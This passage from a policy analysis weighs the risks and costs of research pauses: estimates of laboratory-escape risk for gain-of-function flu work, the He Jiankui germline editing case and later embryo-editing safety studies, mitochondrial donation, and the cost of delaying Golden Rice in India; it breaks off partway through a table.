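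Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, called the factors of 10 and 100 arbitrary. They put the reduction from vaccination and treatment at a factor of five to eight, and only if someone noticed the infection in time and the drugs worked against the altered virus. They also said Fouchier had counted these protections twice, because many of the workers in the accident reports had already received vaccines and prompt treatment.

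The absence of viral infections in the record also does not show that the risk is as small as Fouchier assumed. By the rule of three, zero infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is consistent with a rate of up to 0.15 percent per laboratory-year, slightly below the 0.2 percent that Lipsitch and Inglesby used.

The larger problem is that Fouchier multiplied the effects of the precautions together as if they failed independently. Treatment and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If 5 percent of infections went unnoticed and those workers mixed with other people as usual, these two precautions, which he credited with a 100-fold reduction each, would together reduce the risk about 20-fold instead of 10,000-fold.

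Accidents can also bypass a laboratory's precautions. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014, involving anthrax, Ebola and bird flu, staff moved dangerous material out of its containment laboratory believing that it was harmless or held a milder strain, so the receiving laboratories had no reason to take special care.

Fouchier was right that an average for all BSL-3 laboratories may overstate the risk in an unusually careful one. But his estimate of once in 33 billion years doesn't allow for the chance that the analysis itself is wrong. Even a one-in-a-million chance that he had missed an ordinary route of escape would make up most of the remaining risk.

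If ferret-adapted viruses would probably spread poorly in people, as Fouchier argued, the risk is lower, but so is the value of mutations found in ferrets for identifying dangerous viruses in nature. Lipsitch and Inglesby gave an example in which a quarter of the altered strains would be dangerous to people. The risk would fall to a quarter of their estimate, but health officials who relied on the experiments would focus on the wrong virus three times out of four. Fouchier had already argued that ferrets remain useful for studying how viruses spread through the air, which is a more modest benefit than predicting a pandemic.

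### Gryphon's answer in relative terms

Gryphon Scientific's eight-month study for the government also assessed the risk of accidents. Casagrande (2016) presented the study to the federal biosecurity board in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*. His team modelled three steps: an infection outside containment, an outbreak that escapes local control, and the resulting illness and death. They compared altered viruses with natural strains of the same viruses, because researchers who gave up gain-of-function work might study those strains instead.

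If a laboratory responds to a pause by switching from an altered virus to a natural one, the pause averts only the difference in risk between the two.

Gryphon estimated the rate of laboratory infections relative to the rate in work with seasonal flu at BSL-2, one containment level below BSL-3. Its estimates were 0.10 times the seasonal flu rate for pandemic flu strains at BSL-3, 0.03 times for SARS and 0.01 times for MERS, but nobody knew the seasonal flu rate.

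Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) explained in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* why Gryphon could not provide the absolute risks the NIH had requested. Human error was the main source of risk, but the only measurements they found from a comparable workplace came from a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians in Minnesota. For most errors, they used rates from aviation and nuclear power. They estimated that a person was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to the airflow alarm than an exhaust fan was to fail, so Fouchier's alarms and monitors may protect people less than he assumed.

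Gryphon did make a rough estimate of absolute risk, which Klotz quotes in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (2015). The team knew of no infections over 20 years in about 100 laboratories, most of them studying seasonal flu. Gryphon estimated that if three infections had gone undetected, those laboratories would start a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years.

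In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) cite Gryphon's estimate of a 0.002 to 0.1 percent annual chance that an accident in American research of this kind would cause a pandemic. They also cite a toll of 4 to 80 million deaths from an escaped natural flu strain. Multiplying the two gives 80 to 80,000 expected deaths a year from all such research in the country.

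Klotz, a critic who wants a ban on making bird flu viruses that spread through the air, used Gryphon's numbers to estimate the risk from that work:

- Three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years is 0.15 percent, and multiplying by 0.03 for SARS-level precautions gives 0.0045 percent.
- Gryphon put the chance that an infection starts a local outbreak of seasonal flu at about 2 percent, and the chance that such an outbreak becomes a pandemic at about 20 percent, or 0.4 percent overall.
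- If a quarter of the world caught the virus and 5 percent of them died, about 90 million people would die.

The result is 16.4 expected deaths per laboratory-year. Klotz argues that no ethics committee would approve a study of human volunteers expected to cause that many deaths. He also thinks the true figure could be 50 times higher, because one infected researcher could start a pandemic directly.

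The chance of spread is still in dispute. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) simulated one laboratory worker infected with a virus like the original strain of SARS-CoV-2. Without routine testing, the infection led to an outbreak of at least 50 people in 42 percent of runs. That is far above Gryphon's 2 percent, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because many people have some immunity to seasonal flu, whereas nobody in the simulation was immune, and because an outbreak of 50 people may still die out. Weekly testing cut the chance to between 20 and 30 percent, so this cheap precaution might remove part of the risk without a pause.

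### The accident records

The 0.2 percent infection rate comes from reports to the CDC by laboratories holding select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates as severe threats. The CDC received 639 reports of releases from 2004 to 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013). Eleven of the reports described infections, none of which was fatal or spread to another person.

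Lipsitch and Inglesby also used records from the NIH's BSL-3 laboratories for infectious disease, where staff had three accidental infections in 634,500 hours of work between 1982 and 2003, or about 1 percent per full-time worker per year. Dividing the four infections in the select agent reports by everyone with access gives a rate of 0.006 percent per worker, so the two American rates differ by a factor of more than 150.

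Part of the difference comes from who counts as a worker. The select agent figure includes people who were approved to enter a laboratory but rarely did, and people who worked at other containment levels. The NIH figure includes only hours worked at BSL-3, but it covers the 1980s, when precautions may have been weaker. It is still better for estimating the risk to someone who handles viruses full time, though three infections are too few to determine the rate precisely.

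Under-reporting affects every source. A researcher who catches seasonal flu at work will probably assume it came from a child or a colleague, and Klotz doubts that 100 laboratories had no infections in 20 years. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Supplementary material for "Human error in high-biocontainment labs"* (2019) describes past reporting to the NIH as sporadic. Ritterson and Casagrande found that the United States had no comprehensive system for recording accidents and near misses, and did not know how many high-containment laboratories it had. They wanted a system like the one in American aviation, which collects reports of minor mistakes without blaming the people who report them.

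Worldwide lists of accidents are longer but can't be used to calculate a rate. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes earlier lists as incomplete, partly because they depend on people reporting their own accidents. A review by Stuart Blacksell and colleagues found 309 incidents from 2000 to 2021, eight of them fatal, according to *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*. Procedural errors accounted for 69 percent. Calculating the risk per laboratory-year would require knowing how many laboratories were operating and how many accidents went unreported.

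*Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha et al., 2022) described nine infections. Most of the people infected were well educated and had years of experience. This is a reason not to give experience much weight in a risk estimate, though it doesn't show that experience is useless, since most laboratory workers may be experienced.

The closest real examples of what the critics fear are the SARS infections among staff at high-containment laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. None of them led to a global epidemic. These accidents show that trained people can catch a dangerous respiratory virus at work, and that health officials can contain some escapes. However, SARS is easier to contain than flu because people seldom pass it on before they fall ill.

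Newer publications have not settled the rate. The 2026 simulation by Cohen and colleagues starts with an infected worker, and they cite an estimate by Klotz, based on accidents from 2003 to 2017, for the chance of that infection. Klotz put the chance of a release at about 0.3 percent per laboratory per year. For the 14 laboratories then working on bird flu viruses altered to spread through the air between mammals, he estimated a 16 percent chance of a release into the community within five years and a 2.5 percent chance of a pandemic.

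GAO recommended that a single federal body assess the combined risk from high-containment laboratories, including private ones, but reported that this had not happened by December 2025.

### What the origin of COVID-19 would change

None of the literature GAO reviewed in 2026 identified an outbreak or pandemic that had definitely resulted from gain-of-function research. Seven of the eight experts it interviewed agreed, but the eighth considered it proven beyond reasonable doubt that the research had caused COVID-19. Scientists still disagree about whether the pandemic began with an animal infecting a person or with a laboratory accident.

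A laboratory origin would have a large effect on the estimates and make Klotz's figure hard to believe. Suppose, for illustration, that laboratories worldwide had done 1,000 laboratory-years of work on viruses capable of starting a pandemic. One pandemic in that time would suggest a rate of 0.1 percent per laboratory-year, the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. At the bottom of their range, 0.01 percent, the chance of at least one pandemic would be about 10 percent, and at Klotz's rate it would be about 1 in 5,500.

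A natural origin would change the risk estimates much less. Zero pandemics in 1,000 laboratory-years is consistent with any rate up to 0.3 percent per laboratory-year, so the highest estimates would remain possible.

Proof that COVID-19 came from a laboratory would not settle the case for the 2014 pause. It would mean the pause had failed to prevent the kind of accident its supporters feared, but a worker might have caught a natural virus collected from bats, and the pause allowed research on natural strains. The pause also never covered work funded by other governments, and it ended two years before the pandemic began.

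Some researchers attribute the 1977 flu epidemic to a laboratory accident. Fouchier replies that nobody knows what happened, and that scientists at the time worked with limited containment and tested live strains on people. Even if the epidemic did come from research, it is unclear how much accidents under those conditions indicate about the risk in modern laboratories.

### Expected deaths from the paused projects

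The table applies these estimates to the pause by assuming that each of the eleven projects that stayed paused would have occupied one laboratory for three years, for a total of 33 laboratory-years. It multiplies that total by four sets of published inputs. Fouchier gave no death toll, so the first row uses the smallest that Lipsitch and Inglesby's assumptions allow.

| Inputs | Infection, per laboratory-year | Spreads widely | Deaths if it does | Expected deaths, 33 laboratory-years |
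|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fouchier's highest | 0.0001% | 0.003% | 17 million | 0.02 |
| Klotz, using Gryphon's numbers | 0.0045% | 0.4% | 90 million | 540 |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, lowest | 0.2% | 5% | 17 million | 56,000 |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, highest | 0.2% | 60% | 1.4 billion | 55 million |

The highest result is about three billion times the lowest. If we exclude Fouchier's row because it depends so heavily on round numbers, the ratio is still 100,000 to one.

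The pause averted less than any of these totals. Some of the eleven projects would probably not have produced a virus that could spread between people, and laboratories that stopped one experiment often continued with other flu research. Two of the bird flu projects went ahead later. If all eleven had taken place three years late with the same precautions, the pause would have averted about 9 percent of the expected harm at a 3 percent discount rate.

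No escape from this research is known to have occurred during the pause, but none would have been likely without the pause either. Even at an infection rate of 0.2 percent per laboratory-year, there is about a 94 percent chance that no worker would be infected in 33 laboratory-years. On the highest estimates in the table, the chance that the paused work would have caused a pandemic was about 4 percent. So the pause most likely averted no deaths, and any case for it depends on a small chance of preventing an enormous number.

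No single figure for the averted harm is defensible, and an average of the four rows would be meaningless because the last row would determine it. Choosing between the middle rows depends mostly on two things nobody has measured: how often workers catch these viruses without anyone noticing, and whether a virus altered to spread between ferrets would spread between people.

Even the 540 expected deaths in Klotz's row are a lot for eleven projects, but a small benefit from the research would offset them. Fouchier notes that natural flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years. If each killed 17 million people, the average would be about 570,000 deaths a year, and research that reduced this by 0.1 percent for one year would offset Klotz's figure. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, the research would have to reduce deaths by 1 percent for ten years, which is much harder to believe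 when the practical value of these experiments is still in dispute.

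## Breaches and country comparisons in human germline editing

The evidence on the dangers of germline editing is more direct than the evidence on the paused virus experiments, whose danger nobody has measured. One scientist ignored the restraint on germline editing, and others have since tested what editing does to human embryos in the laboratory. Most countries still observe the restraint, so any estimate of the benefits lost to it is provisional.

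### The He Jiankui case

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. His team had used CRISPR-Cas9 to try to disable the pathway HIV uses to infect cells. A Chinese court later revealed a third edited baby, according to Scientific American.

By then scientists had issued two prominent statements. The 2015 summit said clinical use should depend on safety and a broad social consensus. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies took a more permissive position, saying that trials might one day be acceptable to prevent a serious disease if the couple had no reasonable alternative and the trial had strict oversight and long-term follow-up.

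Scientific American's *CRISPR-Edited Babies Arrived, and Regulators Are Still Racing to Catch Up* reports that He Jiankui claimed to have followed the 2017 panel's practices. The claim does not hold up. The twins' father had HIV, but clinics can already keep a father from passing on the virus by washing his sperm, so the couple had an alternative to editing. Investigators in Guangdong province also reported in January 2019 that He had forged his ethics approval.

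Still, the 2017 criteria were easier to misuse than the 2015 statement, because a scientist could judge for himself that he had met a list of medical criteria but could not plausibly declare on his own that society had reached a consensus. Neither document made anyone responsible for checking.

Several American scientists knew of the plan before the public did. Emails obtained by the Associated Press show that He Jiankui told Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate, about the pregnancy in April 2018. Mello objected and asked not to hear any more, but did not make the news public. Stanford University later investigated three of its researchers who had known something of the plan and found no misconduct. The public learned of the experiment after MIT Technology Review found it in a Chinese clinical trial register. Journalists had also exposed the breaches of the recombinant DNA guidelines. The scientists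 who disapproved of He's plan had no obvious body to report it to, and their disapproval did not stop him.

China's rules forbade what He did, but in 2018 they carried no specific penalty. The court convicted him of illegal medical practice, a general offence, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (then about $430,000). As with Martin Cline in 1980, the punishment came after patients had already taken the risk.

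According to Scientific American, China introduced specific penalties in March 2019. Scientists could be fined up to $15,000 and banned from research for five years, and institutions could lose their medical licences. These fines were far smaller than the one He Jiankui received. China added a stronger deterrent in 2021, when it made implanting an edited embryo a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison.

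Denis Rebrikov, a Moscow biologist, was the next person to announce such a plan, in June 2019. In July the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) said that regulators everywhere should allow no further work of this kind until people had properly considered its implications. By October Rebrikov was saying he would wait for approval from the Russian health ministry.

| Country | Rule on pregnancies in 2018 | What happened next |
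|---|---|---|
| China | Forbidden, without a specific penalty | Three births; He went to prison; a specific crime since 2021 |
| Russia | A general law on genetic engineering, unclear for embryos | Rebrikov announced a plan in 2019, then postponed it |
| United States | A budget clause stops the FDA from reviewing trials | No known births; some companies consider working abroad |
| Britain | Forbidden by law | No known births |

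This pattern fits the idea that scientists are more likely to follow rules with penalties than statements without them, but one breach in four countries is very little evidence. He Jiankui may have worked in China because he lived there. The lack of known births of gene-edited children since 2018 is also weak evidence of compliance, since a clinic that broke the law would hide it and parents would have reason to protect their child's privacy.

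Scientific American also notes that no researchers are known to have violated the US government's 1988 pause on fetal tissue transplants or its 2014 pause on virus experiments. Critics of the EcoHealth Alliance would dispute this for the 2014 pause. Both pauses applied only to federally funded research, so privately funded work did not violate them.

### What early clinical use would have risked

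Cas9 cuts both strands of the DNA, and the cell has to repair the break. Before 2018 the main worries were cuts in the wrong place and mosaicism, in which only some of an embryo's cells carry the edit. Studies since then have found that early human embryos often fail to repair the break at the intended site and then lose part or all of the chromosome, which is a more serious problem.

Zuccaro, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Allele-Specific Chromosome Removal after Cas9 Cleavage in Human Embryos*, targeted a blindness-causing mutation on the chromosome inherited from the father. About half of the breaks remained unrepaired. Alanis-Lobato, Zohren and colleagues (2021), in *Frequent loss of heterozygosity in CRISPR-Cas9–edited early human embryos*, compared embryos from an earlier experiment on the gene *POU5F1*, and some new ones, with unedited controls. Turocy, Jerabek and colleagues (2026),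 in *Asymmetric attrition and secondary chromosome destabilization after double-strand breaks*, cut chromosomes 16 and X near their centres and analysed 109 cells individually.

| Study | What the researchers compared or cut | Chromosome damage |
|---|---|---|
| Zuccaro and colleagues | One site on the father's chromosome 6 | About half of the breaks unrepaired |
| Alanis-Lobato and colleagues | 25 edited samples, 40 controls | Part of chromosome 6 lost or gained at the cut in 16% of edited samples; in no controls |
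| Turocy and colleagues | 27 embryos, cut on chromosomes 16 and X | A loss in at least one cell in 24 embryos (89%) |

The rates differ partly because the studies counted different things. If damage struck 16 percent of cells at random, an eight-cell embryo would have a 75 percent chance of containing at least one damaged cell. Turocy and colleagues also used cuts likely to cause more damage than a treatment would. They targeted both copies of a chromosome, sometimes at three places at once, to study how chromosomes are lost.

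Measurement error may inflate some of the estimates. Researchers must copy the DNA of a single cell many times before reading it, and the copying can miss one parent's version of a gene. *Limitations of gene editing assessments in human preimplantation embryos* (2023) found that 26.6 percent of the sites with two versions appeared to have only one in unedited control cells. The same study confirmed large deletions in stem cells grown from edited embryos, and these cells provide enough DNA for a reliable test. Measurements of the total amount of DNA from each chromosome are less prone to this error, and they also showed losses.

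A 2017 study reported that CRISPR had corrected, in human embryos, a mutation that causes heart disease. In 2020 Columbia University's *Study Identifies Pitfall for Correcting Mutations in Human Embryos with CRISPR* suggested that some embryos may instead have lost the chromosome carrying the mutation. A standard test would then have detected only the healthy version, making the correction appear successful. These results would have mattered a great deal to a clinic that began treatment in 2018. Dieter Egli, who led the Columbia work, doubted that anyone would have tried clinical use "if our results had been known two years ago".

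Most embryos missing a chromosome or a large part of one would probably have died, so early use would have caused many failed fertility treatments and some miscarriages. The greater danger was that a mosaic embryo, in which only some cells were damaged, would survive. A clinic can safely test only a few cells of an embryo. If 16 percent of the cells were damaged and the clinic tested five at random, all five would look normal about 42 percent of the time. The child could then have been born with missing or duplicated DNA, which in some parts of the genome is associated with intellectual disability.

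The three children in China provide little evidence about these risks. A harm that affected one in five children would often affect none of the three, so the lack of reported problems does not prove safety, although some people have taken it as proof. No independent team seems to have published an examination of the children.

The laboratory findings show that the feared harm was real, unlike the later tests of recombinant DNA, but not how much harm the restraint prevented. Without it, careful scientists would probably have found the damage before treating anybody, and a strict regulator would have demanded the data. The restraint mattered most for people like He Jiankui, who would not have waited for the data, and nobody knows how many of them there were.

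The findings also depended on laboratory work that the restraint did not cover. If scientists had accepted the wider halt that Lanphier and colleagues proposed in 2015, they would not have discovered the chromosome losses in human embryos, and the case for caution would still rest largely on experiments with animals and cultured cells.

### Safer editors

Newer tools may avoid much of the damage. A base editor changes one letter of DNA and cuts only one strand. In *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*, Jerabek, Kim and colleagues (2026) used one to edit two genes, *PCSK9*, which affects cholesterol, and *HBG*, which affects haemoglobin. They found the two targeted chromosomes intact in all 117 cells they checked. In 23 cells treated with Cas9 at the same sites, they found about 25 breaks there.

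Finding no damage in 117 cells is consistent with a damage rate of up to 2.6 percent, by the rule of three. The true limit is higher because many of the cells came from the same embryos and were not independent tests.

The team also found mosaicism in seven of the nine embryos it tested. None of the 19 embryos that received the editor as RNA developed beyond the first few cell divisions, while eight of the 25 that received it as a protein did. The researchers call clinical use premature, according to the Center for Genetics and Society, a group critical of heritable editing.

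### How many couples need embryo editing

Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already avoid it by testing embryos made through in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and implanting one without the disease. Editing would offer something new to couples whose embryos will all inherit the disease. This happens when both parents have a recessive disease, which requires two faulty copies of a gene, or when one parent has two faulty copies of a gene for which one faulty copy is enough to cause disease.

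Such couples are rare. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, described in Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States are to couples in this position. The researchers thought this was probably too high, partly because some of these diseases shorten life and affect people's choice of partner. A 2020 report by the American academies and Britain's Royal Society gave larger estimates for some other regions, with perhaps up to 200 couples in India certain to pass on beta thalassemia and perhaps thousands in sub-Saharan Africa certain to pass on sickle cell disease.

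Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises an embryo-editing company, would eventually extend editing to couples who produce few embryos. If both parents carry one faulty copy of a recessive gene, each embryo has a 1 in 4 chance of the disease, and the chance that three embryos all have it is 1 in 64. If the disease needs only one faulty copy and one parent carries it, each embryo has a 1 in 2 chance, and the chance that all three have the disease is 1 in 8. Couples who produce few embryos far outnumber the first group, but they can try another round of IVF. Editing would also put some healthy embryos at risk, because doctors would inject the editor before they could test which embryos needed it.

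Without germline editing, a couple who cannot use embryo testing can still adopt, or have a healthy child with donated eggs or sperm. They lose the chance of a healthy child who is genetically related to both of them, which matters a great deal to some people but is a smaller loss than having to choose between a sick child and none.

So far the restraint has probably done these couples very little harm, because no safe method existed for it to delay. The harm would begin when a method became good enough to use, though it could already be greater if the restraint discouraged people from developing one.

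The small number of couples also means that a properly confined programme could have put fewer than a dozen American births a year at risk. Keeping it confined would have been difficult, however. He Jiankui edited embryos that had no inherited disease to correct, and some supporters of editing openly want it for other purposes. Max Berry, who co-founded the company Nucleostream, told a 2025 meeting in Berkeley that editing to cure disease offered little benefit and that people wanted things like taller and smarter babies.

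### Mitochondrial donation in Britain and the United States

The closest thing to a natural experiment involves a different treatment, for diseases caused by faulty mitochondrial DNA. Mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, have their own small genome, which children inherit from their mothers. About 1 in 5,000 babies is born with such a disease. A woman whose mitochondrial DNA is all faulty will pass the fault on to every child, so embryo testing cannot help her.

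Mitochondrial donation may count as germline modification. In the British version, embryologists fertilise the patient's egg and a donor's egg. Eight to thirteen hours later, they remove the original chromosomes from the donor's egg and replace them with the parents' chromosomes from the patient's egg. The child inherits the parents' chromosomes and almost entirely the donor's mitochondria. A daughter can pass those mitochondria on to her children, which makes the change heritable.

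Britain legalized mitochondrial replacement in 2015 and Australia did so in 2022, according to *Emerging therapeutic strategies for mitochondrial DNA-related diseases* (2026). In the United States, the budget clause that Congress passed in December 2015 blocks both this treatment and embryo editing. Two months later, a committee of the U.S. National Academies concluded that trials could be ethical if doctors at first implanted only male embryos, since men do not pass on their mitochondria, but the clause kept the FDA from considering any trial.

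The Newcastle clinic, the first to receive a British licence, published its results in July 2025. *Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025) reports that 196 women had been referred since 2017 and that the regulator had approved all 32 applications it had decided on. *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease* (Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight of the 22 women whose eggs the clinic fertilised became pregnant. Eight babies had been born, including a pair of twins, and one pregnancy was continuing.

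All eight were healthy at birth and developing normally, and the oldest was five. Tests found no faulty mitochondrial DNA in the blood of five of them. The others had 5, 12 and 16 percent, which is below the level that causes disease. Three had medical problems later:

- One had brief seizures from the age of seven months, which stopped without treatment after three months.
- One had high blood fats and an abnormal heart rhythm. A change of diet resolved the first, and the heart condition responded to drugs.
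- One had a urinary infection, which antibiotics cured.

It is unclear whether the treatment contributed to the heart problem. The mother had extremely high blood fats during pregnancy, and IVF itself is associated with a higher rate of heart defects.

Eight babies are too few to establish safety. Even if none has a harmful level of faulty DNA, the true rate of harmful levels could be as high as 31 percent. In an earlier trial of a related method for infertility, one baby in six had 40 to 60 percent of its mitochondrial DNA from the mother. That trial did not involve faulty mitochondria, but a similar share of maternal mitochondrial DNA in a Newcastle baby could cause disease.

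The British figures allow a rough estimate of what Americans missed. The United States has about five times as many people, so a programme on the same scale would have approved about 160 women and produced about 40 babies by 2025. Fewer women might have taken part, because the British health service pays for the treatment and many Americans would have had to pay for it themselves. Not all 40 babies would have been ill without the treatment, since five of the eight British babies came from families with a form of inherited blindness that many carriers never develop.

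American women could not travel to Newcastle for the treatment, because the programme accepts only women living in Britain. One family instead went to John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor. In 2016 he announced the birth of a boy, after transferring the mother's chromosomes in New York and implanting the embryo in Mexico. In 2017 the FDA told him to stop marketing the method.

The American clause has already harmed families with these diseases in a way that the restraint on embryo editing has not yet done. Britain's experience also weakens the argument that allowing one heritable change makes others hard to refuse. After ten years, the regulator still approves each case separately, and British law still forbids pregnancies with edited embryos. But the results of mitochondrial donation cannot show whether embryo editing is safe, because donation uses mitochondria from healthy people and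 does not cut DNA.

### Basic research on embryos

Opponents of a moratorium worried that it would also discourage laboratory work, but the studies of chromosome damage are evidence that the work continued. In June 2026, the University of Cambridge's *First use of precision editing to study human embryo development* (2026) reported that scientists had used base editing to study a gene's function in human embryos for the first time. They found that the gene, NANOG, is essential to early development, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026).

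The restraint may still have slowed research. Base editing was introduced in 2016, but Egli told Undark that scientists had not tested it extensively in human embryos. The delay has other possible causes, because donated embryos are scarce and the American ban on federal money for embryo research predates the 2015 appeals by 20 years. Nobody seems to have compared the number of embryo-editing papers with that of a similar field, as researchers did for stem cells.

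The source of funding has changed more visibly. Charities paid for Egli's 2020 study. Zimmer (2026) reported in the New York Times that Nucleus Genomics, which sells genetic tests for IVF embryos, will support the next stage of Egli's research. The federal ban probably contributed to this change by leaving scientists with few other funders.

Scientists also disagree about what the informal agreement covered. Alexis Komor, who helped develop base editing, told Scientific American that Egli's latest experiment might have broken a "gentleman's agreement" (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*). The main 2015 statements did not ask scientists to stop laboratory research, and Egli's team implanted none of its embryos. If leading researchers remember the agreement so differently, it is a poor guide for scientists deciding what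 is acceptable.

### The moratorium calls of 2019 and 2025

In March 2019, Eric Lander and colleagues proposed a moratorium of about five years that each country would join voluntarily. Afterwards, a country that wanted to go ahead with germline editing would allow perhaps two years for public discussion and would have to judge that its own society broadly agreed. The NIH and two European societies supported the idea. In April, 62 scientists and industry representatives asked the US health secretary to lead a binding global moratorium, but he had not replied by October.

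Many scientists who opposed early clinical use also opposed a moratorium. Jennifer Doudna thought the word implied an end to discussion, but the recombinant DNA halt led to a famous scientific discussion. Margaret Hamburg, who co-chaired the WHO's expert committee, asked who had the authority to impose a moratorium, how anyone would enforce it and what would end it. Her objections are harder to answer, and the 2019 proposal clearly answered only the last. Konstantin Severinov, a biologist working in Russia and the United States, predicted that some Russian scientists would go ahead whatever foreigners recommended. Rebrikov's retreat suggests that at least one was open to persuasion, although the need for official approval in Russia may have influenced him more.

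Kaan, Xafis and colleagues argue in *Germline genome editing* (2021) that a pause would push researchers to countries with weaker oversight, and that its stigma and paperwork would discourage useful related research. They favor a consensus that scientists and other stakeholders develop and revise as the evidence changes, and that journals, funders, fertility clinics and biotechnology companies enforce.

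The Broad Institute, which licenses several CRISPR tools, already forbids its licensees to use them for germline editing. But something like a loose consensus among scientists also existed in 2018, when He's colleagues disapproved and kept quiet. Kaan and colleagues counted on companies as gatekeepers, but some companies are now trying to bring embryo editing into use.

In *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*, Foong summarises why three cell and gene therapy organisations asked for a ten-year moratorium in May 2025: couples have safer alternatives, editing can miss its target or produce mosaic embryos, and later generations would inherit any mistakes. The organisations also did not want premature attempts on embryos to undermine treatments that edit a patient's own cells. Their members develop those treatments, so they have a commercial interest in avoiding a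 scandal, but the safety arguments are still sound.

### Companies that want to edit embryos

A few months later NPR (2025) reported on the first company to announce publicly that it planned to make gene-edited babies. Cathy Tie, one of its founders, called it Manhattan Project. The company, later renamed Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a dispute between the founders, and Tie started Origin Genomics. Stein (2026) reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that Origin hopes to prove that the benefits of embryo editing outweigh the risks. Origin has promised to work only in the United States, so it cannot start a pregnancy unless Congress drops the budget clause.

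Others may go abroad rather than wait for Congress. Undark reports that Preventive, the company Amato advises, has considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates. Bootstrap Bio, which hopes to edit embryos, has discussed testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. Berry estimated that with enough money someone could implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Kaan and colleagues predicted this displacement, although so far the companies have only talked about it. Their interest in going abroad also suggests that the American clause works, since they would have little reason to leave if they could do the same thing at home.

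Benjamin Hurlbut of Arizona State University credits the clause with allowing time for public debate, but he thinks scientists are losing interest in it. If he is right, society is gaining less from the delay than it could. Researchers have used the time better than legislators, since they found the damage that Cas9 causes and began testing a replacement.

How long a moratorium would delay treatment depends on when editing becomes safe. In June 2025 Amato thought the technology was three to five years from clinical use, while the three organisations thought the necessary research would take much more than a decade. If the organisations are right, a moratorium until 2035 would not delay treatment. If Amato is right, it would delay treatment by five to seven years, losing 14 to 19 percent of the treatment's value under the cost-of-delay formula at a 3 percent discount rate. That delay would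 affect at most about 60 to 85 births among American couples who have no other way to have a healthy child related to both of them.

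## Economic models that put a price on delayed research

A delay that reduces a treatment's value by 14 to 19 percent is hard to weigh against anything else without an estimate of that value. Economists have built models that estimate the value lost to other kinds of delay, and the same methods could put a price on a research pause. The results depend heavily on a few inputs that nobody has measured well.

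### The delay to Golden Rice in India

Rice plants make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, in their leaves but not in their grain. Golden Rice has two added genes that make the grain produce it too. Vitamin A deficiency blinds between 250,000 and 500,000 children a year, and the developers hoped Golden Rice would help children who eat little besides rice. They had a prototype in 1999, but no country had approved Golden Rice by 2013. The delay came from slow approval rather than a research pause, but Wesseler and Zilberman treat such a delay as equivalent to a temporary ban.

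Researchers estimated the cost of delaying Golden Rice in India by ten years, using the pessimistic scenario from an earlier study, in which the rice would save about 204,000 years of healthy life annually. They valued each of those years at $500, which they consider low, and used a 3 percent discount rate. After subtracting about $20 million for publicity and plant breeding, they put the present value of introducing the rice in 2002 at $2.76 billion. Introducing it in 2012 would have been worth $2.06 billion, so the delay cost $707 million, which matches the basic delay formula. India also lost 1.4 million years of healthy life, or 2 million without discounting.

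Their main result is a larger figure, $1.7 billion, which is easy to mistake for the cost of the delay. It is the smallest harm that Indian officials must have feared from Golden Rice if waiting was a sensible choice for them. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Approving the rice in 2002 was worth $2.76 billion minus the feared harm.
2. Waiting was worth $1.07 billion. This assumes that officials expected to learn the truth after ten years on average, and saw a 50 percent chance that the fear would prove unfounded and they could approve the rice.
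3. Waiting was therefore better only if the feared harm exceeded $2.76 billion minus $1.07 billion, or $1.7 billion.

The $1.7 billion estimate assumes that officials thought the rice was 50 percent likely to be harmless. At 90 percent, the estimate would fall to about $0.8 billion, and at 10 percent it would rise to about $2.6 billion. Wesseler and Zilberman call the $1.7 billion an indicator of the opposition's "economic power", but that interpretation makes sense only if India had a usable rice to approve.

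The main dispute is whether Golden Rice was basically ready in 2002. Glenn Stone of Washington University in St. Louis and Dominic Glover of the Institute of Development Studies in Britain call the claim that it was "silly", according to WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020). In *Disembedding grain*, they argue that the main obstacle in the Philippines was the difficulty of breeding the trait into varieties that grow well there. The Philippine Rice Research Institute's own trials in 2012 and 2013 support them, because the rice reached its beta-carotene target but yielded less than comparable local varieties (PhilRice, 2014). *Molecular and Functional Characterization of GR2-R1 Event Based Backcross Derived Lines* (Bollinedi, Gopala Krishnan and colleagues, 2017) described plants in India that were dwarfed and produced far less grain because the inserted DNA had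 disrupted one of the rice's own genes.

The table keeps Wesseler and Zilberman's other inputs and changes only the year in which farmers could have planted the rice.

| Year the rice was ready | Cost of the delay up to 2012 | Years of healthy life lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | $707 million | 1.4 million |
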